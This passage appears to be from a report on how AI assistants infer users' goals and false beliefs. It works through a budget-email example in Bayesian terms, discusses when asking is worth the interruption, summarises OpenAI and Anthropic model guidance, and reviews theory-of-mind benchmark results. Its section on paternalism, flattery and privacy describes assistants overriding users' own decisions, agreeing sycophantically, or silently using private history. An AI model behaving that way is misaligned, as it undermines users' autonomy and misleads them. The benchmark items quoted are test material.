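Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that if CLIPS treated its own behaviour as evidence, it might infer from its inaction so far that the person's goal needed no help. CLIPS therefore updates only on what the person does. For the same reason, an assistant that opens the shared copy of a budget on its own initiative mustn't later count this as a sign that the user wants that copy.

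CLIPS can't represent a mistaken user, because it assumes the user plans from the true state of the game. It also needs a complete list of possible goals.

### The budget request in numbers

The budget request shows what the missing part adds. The user has written "Send the budget to Dana", and the copy on the shared drive is from yesterday. Suppose that, before the request, the assistant assigns an 80% chance that the user wants Dana to have the newest figures and a 20% chance that they want her to have yesterday's version. It also assigns a 70% chance that the user thinks the drive copy is current and a 30% chance that they know it is old. These numbers and the likelihoods in the table are invented.

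| Goal | The user thinks the drive copy is | Prior | Likelihood of the request | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest figures | Current | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.448 | 0.858 |
| Newest figures | Old | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Yesterday's version | Current | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Yesterday's version | Old | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.069 |

The likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, because each is the chance that a user in that position would send this request rather than say something else. Someone who wants the newest figures and thinks they are on the drive has no reason to say more, so the short request is very likely. Someone who wants the newest figures but knows the drive copy is old would normally say where the new one is. A user who wants yesterday's version and knows it is on the drive might also send the short request, but might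 write "yesterday's budget" to be safe, so that row has 0.6 rather than 0.8.

The first two rows together give the newest figures a probability of about 0.90. A second assistant, which assumes the user knows what it knows, uses only the likelihoods for "old". It compares 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and gives the newest figures a probability of 0.40. Both assistants received the same words and started with the same probabilities for the user's goals, but the second favors the less likely goal because it assumes the user knows a fact that only the assistant had looked up.

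The user's goal and belief were independent before the request, but they aren't afterwards. If the user wants the newest figures, there is now a 95% chance that they think the drive copy is current. If they want yesterday's version, the chance is 28%. Anything the assistant later learns about one will therefore change its estimate of the other.

The independence assumption is doubtful even at the start, since a user who wants an old version has probably thought about which version is where. If such a user has only a 30% chance of thinking the drive copy is current, the probability that the goal is to get the newest figures becomes 0.84 instead of 0.90, so the simplification makes little difference in this case.

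### When a question is worth the interruption

The assistant still has to choose a reply. Let sending the drive copy be worth 10 if the user wanted yesterday's version and −5 if they didn't, and let asking be worth 3. If y is the probability that the user wanted yesterday's version, sending is worth

10y − 5(1 − y) = 15y − 5

Sending is worth more than 3 only if y is above 8/15, or about 0.53. The first assistant puts y at 0.10, so it values sending at about −3.6 and asks. The second puts y at 0.60, so it values sending at 4 and sends a file that is probably the wrong one.

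The 3 summarises a longer calculation. For each answer the user might give, the assistant works out the best reply it could then make. It averages the values of those replies, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the cost of asking:

value of asking = Σ_answer P(answer) × (value of the best reply after that answer) − cost

Suppose any answer to the question would lead to Dana getting the right file, worth 10, and the delay and interruption subtract 7. Asking is then worth 3. The planner in McEleney's *Bayesian games* (2006) makes this kind of comparison for every move, simulating the conversation that would follow under each belief the user might hold and weighting each outcome by the probability of that belief. CLIPS can't do this. It compares actions as if its uncertainty about the goal would disappear after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information.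 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave asking questions to future work.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Sending pays if y exceeds | Assistant that infers the user's belief | Assistant that assumes the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | y = 0.10, asks | y = 0.60, sends |
| The chance that the user thinks the copy is current falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.53 | y = 0.27, asks | y = 0.60, sends |
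| Dana is comparing versions, so the prior for yesterday's rises from 0.2 to 0.75 | 0.53 | y = 0.56, sends | y = 0.95, sends |
| The wrong file would do more harm, −20 instead of −5 | 0.77 | y = 0.10, asks | y = 0.60, asks |
| A question costs only 2, so asking is worth 8 | 0.87 | y = 0.10, asks | y = 0.60, asks |

In the last two rows, the second assistant still has the wrong idea of the user but does the right thing. When the stakes are high or a question would be little trouble, an assistant is more likely to ask, which protects it from its own errors about what people believe. The danger is greatest when a mistake looks minor and a question looks annoying, as in much ordinary office work.

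The first assistant's choice hardly depends on the 70%. With the other numbers fixed, it would send the file only if it had started out more than 96% sure that the user knew the copy was old. So a rough estimate of the user's belief is enough, as long as the assistant doesn't treat a guess as a certainty.

### A false belief or an unusual goal?

Of the four combinations, an ordinary goal with a false belief and an unusual goal with a true belief explain the short request almost equally well. Their likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.6, so the request favours the first by only 4 to 3. Nearly all the difference in the result comes from the priors, which favour the first by more than 9 to 1. If the likelihoods were equal, the assistant would learn nothing from the request about which combination was right, even if it heard the same request every week.

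Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, found the same ambiguity in people's explanations. They showed 31 participants the path of someone who walks to a doughnut shop although another is slightly nearer. Some wrote that he didn't know about the nearer shop. Others thought that he preferred the farther one, or that he had been heading for a vegetarian café and gave in to temptation. Participants gave ignorance and preference as explanations more often than temptation, and the researchers' model also ranked them higher. A system that assumed he had full knowledge would have to attribute his choice to taste, temptation or chance.

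Watching for longer can help if the person learns from experience, because they should make fewer choices based on mistakes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some methods can recover the preferences of someone who is still learning, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

An assistant may find out more quickly by asking the person, but an obvious question may fail to separate the two explanations. For example, if it asks, "Shall I send the copy on the shared drive?", a user will say yes whether they want the newest figures and think they are on the drive, or want yesterday's version and know it is there. A yes slightly raises the probability that the user wants the newest figures, from 0.90 to 0.93, but the assistant now seems to have permission to send the old ones.

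"Which version should Dana get?" is a better question because it separates the goals. But if the user answers "the newest", they probably still think that the newest version is on the drive. The most useful wording states the disputed fact and then asks about the goal: "The copy on the drive is from yesterday. Should Dana get that one, or this morning's?" A user with a false belief will be surprised, and one with an unusual goal will say "yes, yesterday's". In the doughnut case, the equivalent is to tell the man about the nearer shop and see where he goes tomorrow.

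### Acting, stating an assumption, asking and correcting

The assistant can send the file silently, ask a question, send the file and say which version it sent, or just tell the user that the drive copy is old.

Stating the assumption makes an error easier to repair. If it lowers the value of a correct guess from 10 to 9, because the user has more to read, and raises the value of a wrong one from −5 to −2, because the user can send the right file at once, then acting this way is worth 11y − 2. This is better than asking when y is above 0.45, and sending the file without a note is better still only when y is above 0.75. The second assistant, with its y of 0.60, would send the file with a note. It would still probably send the wrong one, but a user who read the note would find out before Dana had used the figures.

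The value of a correction depends more on what the user believes than on their goal. After the request, the probability that the user thinks the drive copy is current rises from 0.70 to 0.89, so the copy's date is very likely to be news to them.

| Reply | In the budget case | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Send the drive copy | One goal is very likely, or every likely goal calls for the same action | The user learns of a mistake from Dana |
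| Act and state the assumption | "I've sent yesterday's version" | One goal is fairly likely and the user can undo the action | The user doesn't read the note |
| Ask | "Which version should Dana get?" | The answer would change what the assistant does, and the user can give it | The user answers from the same false belief |
| Correct | "The copy on the drive is from yesterday" | The user probably has a fact wrong, and the assistant has checked it | The assistant is the one who is mistaken |

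The assistant can also look for an action that serves several possible goals. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' problems, a person asks for a red door to be opened, but there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both gems the person might want. In the budget example, the assistant could write the email to Dana and wait for the user's reply before adding the attachment, since both possible goals need the email.

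### Do language models ask when they should?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking questions helps coding agents. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 real reports of problems in Python projects, removing most of the technical detail. The agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

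The models rarely asked questions unless the instructions required it. When required to ask, every model solved more tasks than it did from the short report alone, by as much as 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

In a second experiment, the agents received either a full or a short report and had to decide for themselves whether to ask questions. The neutral instruction was that they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one was that questions were critical to success.

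| Model | Failed to ask about a short report (neutral) | Asked needlessly (neutral) | Failed to ask about a short report (strong) | Asked needlessly (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about almost everything and DeepSeek ask about almost nothing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by adding "ask if unsure" to the instructions, at least for models of this generation, which are now old.

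The questions also differed in quality. The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know. Qwen sometimes asked where a file was, got the answer, and then searched for the file anyway.

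The simulated user always cooperated and never tired of questions, which favours asking. Some models may also have seen these reports in training, which would let them fill the gaps from memory and make questions look less useful than they are. More importantly for belief attribution, the short reports omitted information but contained nothing false, so they don't test whether an agent would notice a user's mistake.

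Later work examines which questions are worth asking the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success on software tasks and which questions users can answer, then uses the results to train a model to ask questions. This approach is close to the formula above, with the probabilities and values estimated from data. It considers only one round of questions, so it does not address when an agent should stop work to ask another.

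People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked an assistant's answers less when it had asked them questions first, which is some reason not to reward questions too freely. Even a question about the wrong thing could make people check less.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, because instructions don't address every situation.

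In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful where people need it most, in cases they didn't foresee. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to facts they lack or to a chance to think again. If a user asks it to send an angry email, for example, it can point out that they may regret this. But it must not act as if they have already changed their mind just because it predicts they will.

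An earlier version, from OpenAI (2025), gives a more practical test. The user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goal, and ask about those where appropriate. Sorting the files into folders would do little harm whatever the user meant, but deleting them is right on only one reading and may be impossible to undo.

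Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as a guideline in the 2025 Spec. A guideline is a weak default that context can override without an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic takes a similar position on intentions in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It wants Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to the goals and unstated standards behind them, and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies' documents differ mainly in form, with OpenAI's consisting of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's putting more weight on character and virtue.

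Neither approach gives a threshold like the 0.53 above, and probably no single threshold could cover every task. Much therefore depends on the examples, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. We also can't learn from these documents how the models actually behave. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

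### Paternalism, flattery and privacy

An assistant that looks behind a request for the "real" goal may overrule the person who made it. The budget example avoids this because g covers only goals that the user might have, and the assistant corrects a fact about a file. It would be paternalistic to hold the email back because the assistant thought the budget too generous. It is harder to tell whether intervening is paternalistic with the angry email, where the user has every fact right and may only be in a temper. OpenAI's answer is to raise the point once and leave the decision to the user, which seems right for the user's own affairs.

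The user's reply must also be able to override the assistant's expectations. Suppose the user answers, "I know it's old, send it anyway." Someone who wants yesterday's version might be 90 times as likely to say this as someone who wants the newest figures. The probability of "yesterday's" then rises from 0.10 to 0.91, and the assistant sends the file. If the assistant had started out far more confident that the user wanted the newest figures, the same calculation could leave it in doubt. But a clear statement of what someone wants, from a person entitled to decide, should settle the matter, even though under Bayes' rule it is just one more piece of evidence.

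Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might undermine users' own beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appears to be growing. A user who deferred to the assistant's guess about their goals would be mildly disempowered in the same way.

The opposite fault is flattery. An assistant that keeps a careful record of the user's beliefs could start telling the user that they are all true. To avoid this, the assistant should use the user's belief in the likelihood, to explain the request, and its own belief in the value of each reply, to predict what will happen. If it used the user's belief in both places, it would assume that the drive copy held the newest figures and value sending it at about 8.6, when the correct value is −3.6.

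This separation works for a file's date, which the assistant can check. It gives less protection when the assistant has no firm view of its own, or when its training has rewarded it for agreeing with people. The 2025 Model Spec had a separate rule against sycophancy, and an assistant that models the user's beliefs still needs such a rule.

Privacy is a harder problem, because better estimates of what someone believes require more information about them. The new Model Spec has a subsection on using context carefully. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model shouldn't generalise too far from a user's history, let that history override the details of a request, or reveal private information,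 and where possible it should draw on memories silently or naturally.

If the assistant acts on a belief it attributes to the user without saying so, it hides the attribution from the only person who could correct it. For example, if it remembers that the user once confused two versions of a file and silently assumes they have done so again, the user may never learn why it keeps questioning their requests.

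A partial remedy is to use the arithmetic to identify when more information would be useless. In the budget case, the assistant asks unless it is more than 96% sure that the user knows the copy is old. Searching the user's messages for hints about what they know therefore wouldn't change that decision unless the assistant found nearly conclusive evidence. Asking one question about the file would settle the matter without the assistant having to read anything the user hadn't chosen to share.

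## Testing whether a model attributes beliefs correctly

Most of the evidence on how well language models attribute beliefs comes from tests that psychologists originally wrote for children. Recent models get nearly full marks on the standard versions. They make more mistakes when a test includes characters whose beliefs are true, asks about beliefs a character no longer holds, or gives no hint that beliefs matter.

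### The false-belief test

The false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, checks whether someone can separate what is true from what another person believes. In the version *OmniToM* uses as an illustration, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. To predict that Bob will look in the box, a reader has to set aside the ball's real location (level 0) and use Bob's belief about it (level 1).

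In 1985, Perner and Wimmer added a nested form, level 2, which asks what one character thinks another believes. For example, where does Bob think Alice believes the ball is? Bob didn't see Alice move the ball, so he thinks she believes it is still in the box. In the illustration, a model answers the first question correctly but gets this one wrong.

A reader who always answered "the box" would get both questions right, so this story can't test whether someone distinguishes the two levels of belief. If Bob instead watches the move through a window without Alice noticing, he believes the ball is in the basket but Alice thinks he believes it is in the box, so the two questions have different answers.

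### What a sound test needs

The versions of the budget request in the table form a small test. In each one, the model receives the conversation and the file's date and must identify what the user believes.

| Version | What the model reads | Correct attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The user is wrong | The user corrected the totals this morning and asks the assistant to send the budget. The shared copy dates from yesterday | The user thinks the shared copy has the new totals |
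| The user is right | The same, but the shared copy dates from this morning and has the new totals | The user thinks the shared copy has the new totals |
| The user knows that the copy is old | As in the first version, but the user asks for "yesterday's version, the one on the drive" | The user thinks the shared copy has the old totals |
| One level deeper | As in the first version, but the assistant has said that the copy is old and the user has disagreed | The user thinks the assistant believes the copy is old |
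| Reworded | As in the first version, with a guest list instead of a budget | The user thinks the shared copy has the latest names |
| Changed over time | As in the first version, but the user then says "Oh, I thought it had updated" | The user thought the copy had the new totals, and no longer does |

Each of the first three versions detects a different shortcut. A model that attributes its own beliefs to the user fails when the user is wrong, one that treats every user as mistaken fails when the user is right, and one that always treats users as believing their files are current fails when the user asks for the old one. The second model would get full marks on a test with only mistaken users, but in use it would keep correcting people who had made no error.

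Questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes, should be scored separately, because a model can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The test should also include a reworded version of the story, since the original may have been in the model's training data. People should take the test too, because a question that most of them get wrong may be badly written.

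### Scores on standard stories

Street and colleagues made an early comparison of language models with adults at deeper levels. They wrote seven short stories about situations such as office rivalry and a family surprise, and asked whether statements about the characters' mental states were true. GPT-4, tested in January 2024, got 88.6% right overall and adults got 90.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Google's Flan-PaLM got 84.3%. The table converts the orders used in their study into the levels used here.

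| Level | Street and colleagues' order | Adults | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Third | 92.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 3 | Fourth | 82.1% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| 4 | Fifth | 98.2% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| 5 | Sixth | 82.1% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

GPT-4 scored higher than adults at the sixth order, but the difference wasn't significant in Street and colleagues' own test, although they describe it as exceeding human performance. The adults' lead at the fifth order was significant. Each order had only 14 different statements. The adult score also uses the answer that most people gave to each statement, so it is probably higher than a typical person's score. Only Flan-PaLM got steadily worse at higher orders. The scores of adults and GPT-4 fell and then rose again, which is another reason to score each order separately.

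The basic stories are too easy for newer models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can reason before they answer. Every model got full marks on the first-order stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the nested ones.

The team then wrote 14 altered stories, following Tomer Ullman, who showed in 2023 that small changes to such stories made GPT-3 fail. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes "nike shoes" on it himself and then reads the label. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

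Every model did badly on four of the 14 stories. On the other ten, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. In one of the four difficult stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see where it is when he comes back. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

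De Haan and colleagues suggest that this change is hard for a system that can't picture the room. Another possible reason Claude attributed a false belief to someone who could see the truth is that it recognised the familiar plot and supplied its usual ending.

Older reasoning models made this error often. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for ParaphrasedToMi, which pairs reworded false-belief stories with matching stories in which the character's belief is true.

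| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |

o1-preview looks perfect when tested only on false beliefs, but an assistant that made its errors about characters who were right would see misunderstandings in most users who had none. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When o3-mini's reasoning effort went from low to high, its score on characters who were right fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, while the full o1 model's rose from 37% to 49%. These models are now out of date, but their results are a reason to distrust any score that covers only mistaken characters.

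### When nobody mentions beliefs

A question such as "Where does Bob think the ball is?" gives the model a hint to consider Bob's belief, but users' requests rarely contain such a hint. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models only on what a character would do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, and the reader learns that the dog has found an injured person among the trees. Mark can't see this, and the model has to predict whether he will look for the dog or call an ambulance.

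A second test used longer stories and asked the model whether each one made sense. Half did, and in the other half a character acted on something they couldn't have known. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| | Predicted the next action | Accepted the sound stories | Caught the impossible knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% |
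| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 93% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro caught most of the errors but also rejected 72% of the sound stories. GPT-5.4 did the reverse. The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions for each test.

When the researchers told the models to pay attention to what the characters knew, accuracy at predicting actions rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best score reached 85%. But the right answer in that test is always what someone without the information would do, so a model could improve just by assuming that characters know less. The same instruction also raised accuracy by 12.6 points on the second test, where half the stories are sound, so at least some of the gain looks real. The models could often track what a character knew, but didn't do so unless prompted.

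Current models also trail people in following who heard what in a conversation. FANToM (Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses small talk in which people leave, miss something and come back. Its strictest measure requires a model to correctly answer every question about the same missed information. GPT-4 did this 12.3% of the time in 2023. In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the test, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. People scored 87.5% in the original study.

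The models erred by attributing either too much knowledge to a person or too little. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if a man who joined late knew what the others had said before he arrived. GPT-5.5 left someone out of a list of people who knew a fact, although he had been there to hear it.

A few of the answers marked wrong were reasonable. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina by the name of another woman, who had heard his story earlier. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know the story. The model answered that he thinks she does, since he seems to have confused the two women. The rerun also used a language model to mark the answers, unlike the original, so the gap between models and people is approximate.

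### Right answers from wrong beliefs

A model can answer a question correctly and still be wrong about who believes what. *OmniToM* tests for this by having models list the facts in each of 895 stories, each character's beliefs, and the characters' beliefs about one another's beliefs. In a second task, models label beliefs from a list. The labels include whether a belief is true, how the character acquired it, and whether the information is private, shared by some characters or public.

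Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the best lists, with an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of listed beliefs that were correct with the share of correct beliefs that were listed. Models found facts more easily than beliefs. In the labelling task, the best overall accuracy was about 86%, but no model got above 75% on who had access to the information. Most models did worst on information shared by some of the characters, which is discouraging for an assistant that has to decide which beliefs are mutual.

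Models that were good at listing characters' beliefs were not necessarily good at answering questions. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but ninth at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. In some cases, a model answered every question about a story correctly but wrote that a character knew about an event that happened while that character was away.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, but its lists of beliefs scored only 72.9 against lists that people wrote for 21 trial stories. GPT-5 judged whether two differently worded beliefs matched, and replacing it with Llama 3.3 raised scores by 14 to 19 points but hardly changed the ranking.

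### Beliefs that change

An assistant sometimes has to recall what a user used to believe, in order to explain an earlier request. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this with 5,794 multiple-choice questions about conversations in which someone changes their mind. In their example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice.

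| Question | Average accuracy of six models |
|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% |
| What does Alex believe after the change? | 63.9% |
| What did Alex believe before the change? | 27.7% |

Llama 3.3 70B, the best model, answered only 40.9% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 12.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so Llama 3.1 8B must have picked a wrong answer more often than chance. That answer was probably the new belief, which was among the options in the researchers' example.

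The models were small or old, and the study includes no human scores. A language model wrote the conversations and language models checked the questions, so poor questions may account for some of the difficulty. The failure still supports keeping a dated record of the user's beliefs, as described earlier, rather than expecting a model to reconstruct them from the conversation.

### Puzzles with a partial view

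Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, used logic puzzles to separate reasoning about knowledge from recognising a familiar problem. The best-known is the Muddy Children puzzle. In a version with two children, one has a muddy forehead, and each child can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if their own forehead is muddy.

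1. The muddy child sees a clean forehead. Somebody is muddy, so it must be her, and she says that she knows.
2. The clean child sees a muddy forehead and at first can't tell whether he is muddy too.
3. He then hears that she knows. If he had been muddy, she would have been unsure, so he concludes that he is clean.

With more children, a formula gives the answer. If k children are muddy, everyone can see everyone else, and the father says that at least q are muddy, then the muddy children know their own state in round k − q + 1 and the clean children know theirs one round later. A model that has learned the formula can answer without considering what any child knows.

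The researchers tested two changes separately. In one test, they moved the puzzle to new settings, such as gymnasts waiting to hear who has reached a final. In the other, they let each person see only a random selection of the others, so that the formula no longer worked. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Full view, classic setting | Full view, new setting | Partial view, classic setting | Partial view, new setting |
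|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The models did almost as well on puzzles in new settings as in the classic ones when everyone in the puzzle could see everyone else, so they hadn't just memorised the old puzzles. All of them did worse when people could see only some of the others. In that case, GPT-5 did worse in the classic settings than in the new ones, perhaps because the familiar settings led it to use a method that no longer applied.

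The puzzles with partial views are also harder. They involve ten people and three rounds of deduction, and many people would probably fail them without pen and paper, though the study didn't test any human solvers. Still, the study shows that success on a well-known puzzle is poor evidence of how a model will do when each party sees something different, as a user and an assistant nearly always do.

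### Do models have a theory of mind?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that high scores don't settle this question. They say a theory of mind must be a single set of principles that connects beliefs and desires to actions in any setting. Those principles should support inference from mental states to actions and from actions to mental states.

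GPT-4o was given two sets of problems with the same logic. In the first set, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and may dislike one of the fruits. In the second set, the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, with film genres in place of fruit.

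In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions fitted a model of human reasoning better than any simpler rule. But its predictions about fruit had a correlation of only 0.48 with its predictions about the matching film problems. When it reasoned backwards from actions, its judgements about beliefs correlated fairly well between the settings (0.78), but its judgements about desires hardly did (0.18). Even within one setting, the mental states it inferred from an action didn't reliably lead it to predict that action. The weak result for desires is the most worrying for an assistant, which has to infer goals from requests.

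There are three replies to this argument. First, the experiment used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to do no better, but they didn't test any. Second, walking 50 steps and waiting 85 minutes are different burdens, so someone with a single consistent theory might treat them differently. The researchers themselves think this difference explains part of the drop. Third, they compare GPT-4o with near-perfect consistency instead of with people, who may not be perfectly consistent either. Only the first and third replies also apply to the inconsistency within one setting.

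Street and colleagues reply more generally that a person can have an ability and fail to use it. They would accept that a model has the ability even if it works differently from a human mind, as long as its method is general and robust. Muchovej and colleagues demand something similar, so the two teams disagree more about whether models meet the standard than about the standard itself.

De Haan and colleagues treat behaving as if one has a skill as having it. They read the failures on altered stories as a sign that models have the ability but don't always use it. Yang and colleagues improved results with a single instruction, which fits this reading, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that the models don't yet understand how people's actions depend on what they know.

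Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ask how much of people's performance on false-belief tasks a system could learn from patterns in text alone. They gave 41 open-weight models stories ending in an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the", and compared the probabilities of "box" and "basket". Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which varied whether John saw the book being moved, which place the text mentioned first and which last, and whether the final sentence said what John "thinks" or where he "looks".

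Fourteen of the models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's size. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of John's knowledge on people's answers, which suggests that people use more than the patterns these models had learned.

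Language statistics could explain a smaller effect. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks". The verb in a test question can therefore make a wrong answer more likely.

The tested models were mostly small ones from before 2026, and they completed sentences without reasoning. Their scores don't show what the best current systems can do. Trott and colleagues left those systems out because their developers don't disclose their training methods.

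Another approach is to look inside a model. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) intervened in the internal workings of small open models as they read about an object whose colour a character was wrong about. It concludes that the models separate the believed colour from the real one by how they route information, rather than by storing the two in different places. When a question didn't specify which colour it meant, the models usually gave the real one. The paper doesn't test whether models can use a belief to predict an action.

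An assistant's developer needs to know whether a model's ability to attribute beliefs carries over to requests that look nothing like the test. The evidence on this is mixed, even for recent models. The developer doesn't have to settle whether the ability amounts to a theory of mind.

### When the user states the belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested a case closer to an assistant's situation in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025). The user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false.

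*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the test with ten open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5 from 2026, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones with "I believe", 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember", and 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt".

The five largest models usually acknowledged a false belief that the user held with 80% confidence, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was 100% confident. Users are most likely to act on the beliefs they are sure of, so those are the most important for an assistant to record.

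The researchers found that many models were checking the claim instead of answering the question. When a model's reasoning contained a fact-check, it acknowledged false beliefs 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% otherwise. To test whether fact-checking was the cause, they added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table shows how often models acknowledged a false belief under each instruction.

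| How the user puts it | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models were mixing up level 0 and level 1, and one sentence of instruction corrected much of the error. But simply forbidding fact-checking would make the assistant miss mistakes it should correct. A safer design would ask the model separately what the user believes and whether that belief is true, and store both answers.

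"Do I believe that X?" is an odd question to ask right after saying that you believe X, and some people might also take it as asking whether X is true. The study includes no human scores, so it doesn't show how many people would. It also didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, so it doesn't show whether the strongest current systems still make this mistake.

### Characters in stories and users in conversation

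In all these studies except the tests of stated beliefs, the questions are about a character or a player in a puzzle. The next table shows how far some of the studies meet the other requirements.

| Test | Includes people who are right | Levels | Changes the wording or setting | Asks about earlier beliefs | Scores for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott and colleagues | Yes | 1 | Yes | No | 613 people |
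| Yang and colleagues | In one of two tests | 1 | Different genres | No | Two people |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | 1 and 2 | No | Yes | None |
| *OmniToM* | Yes | 1 to 3 | No | Not separately | None |
| Nguyen and Salim | Yes | 1 | Yes | No | None |

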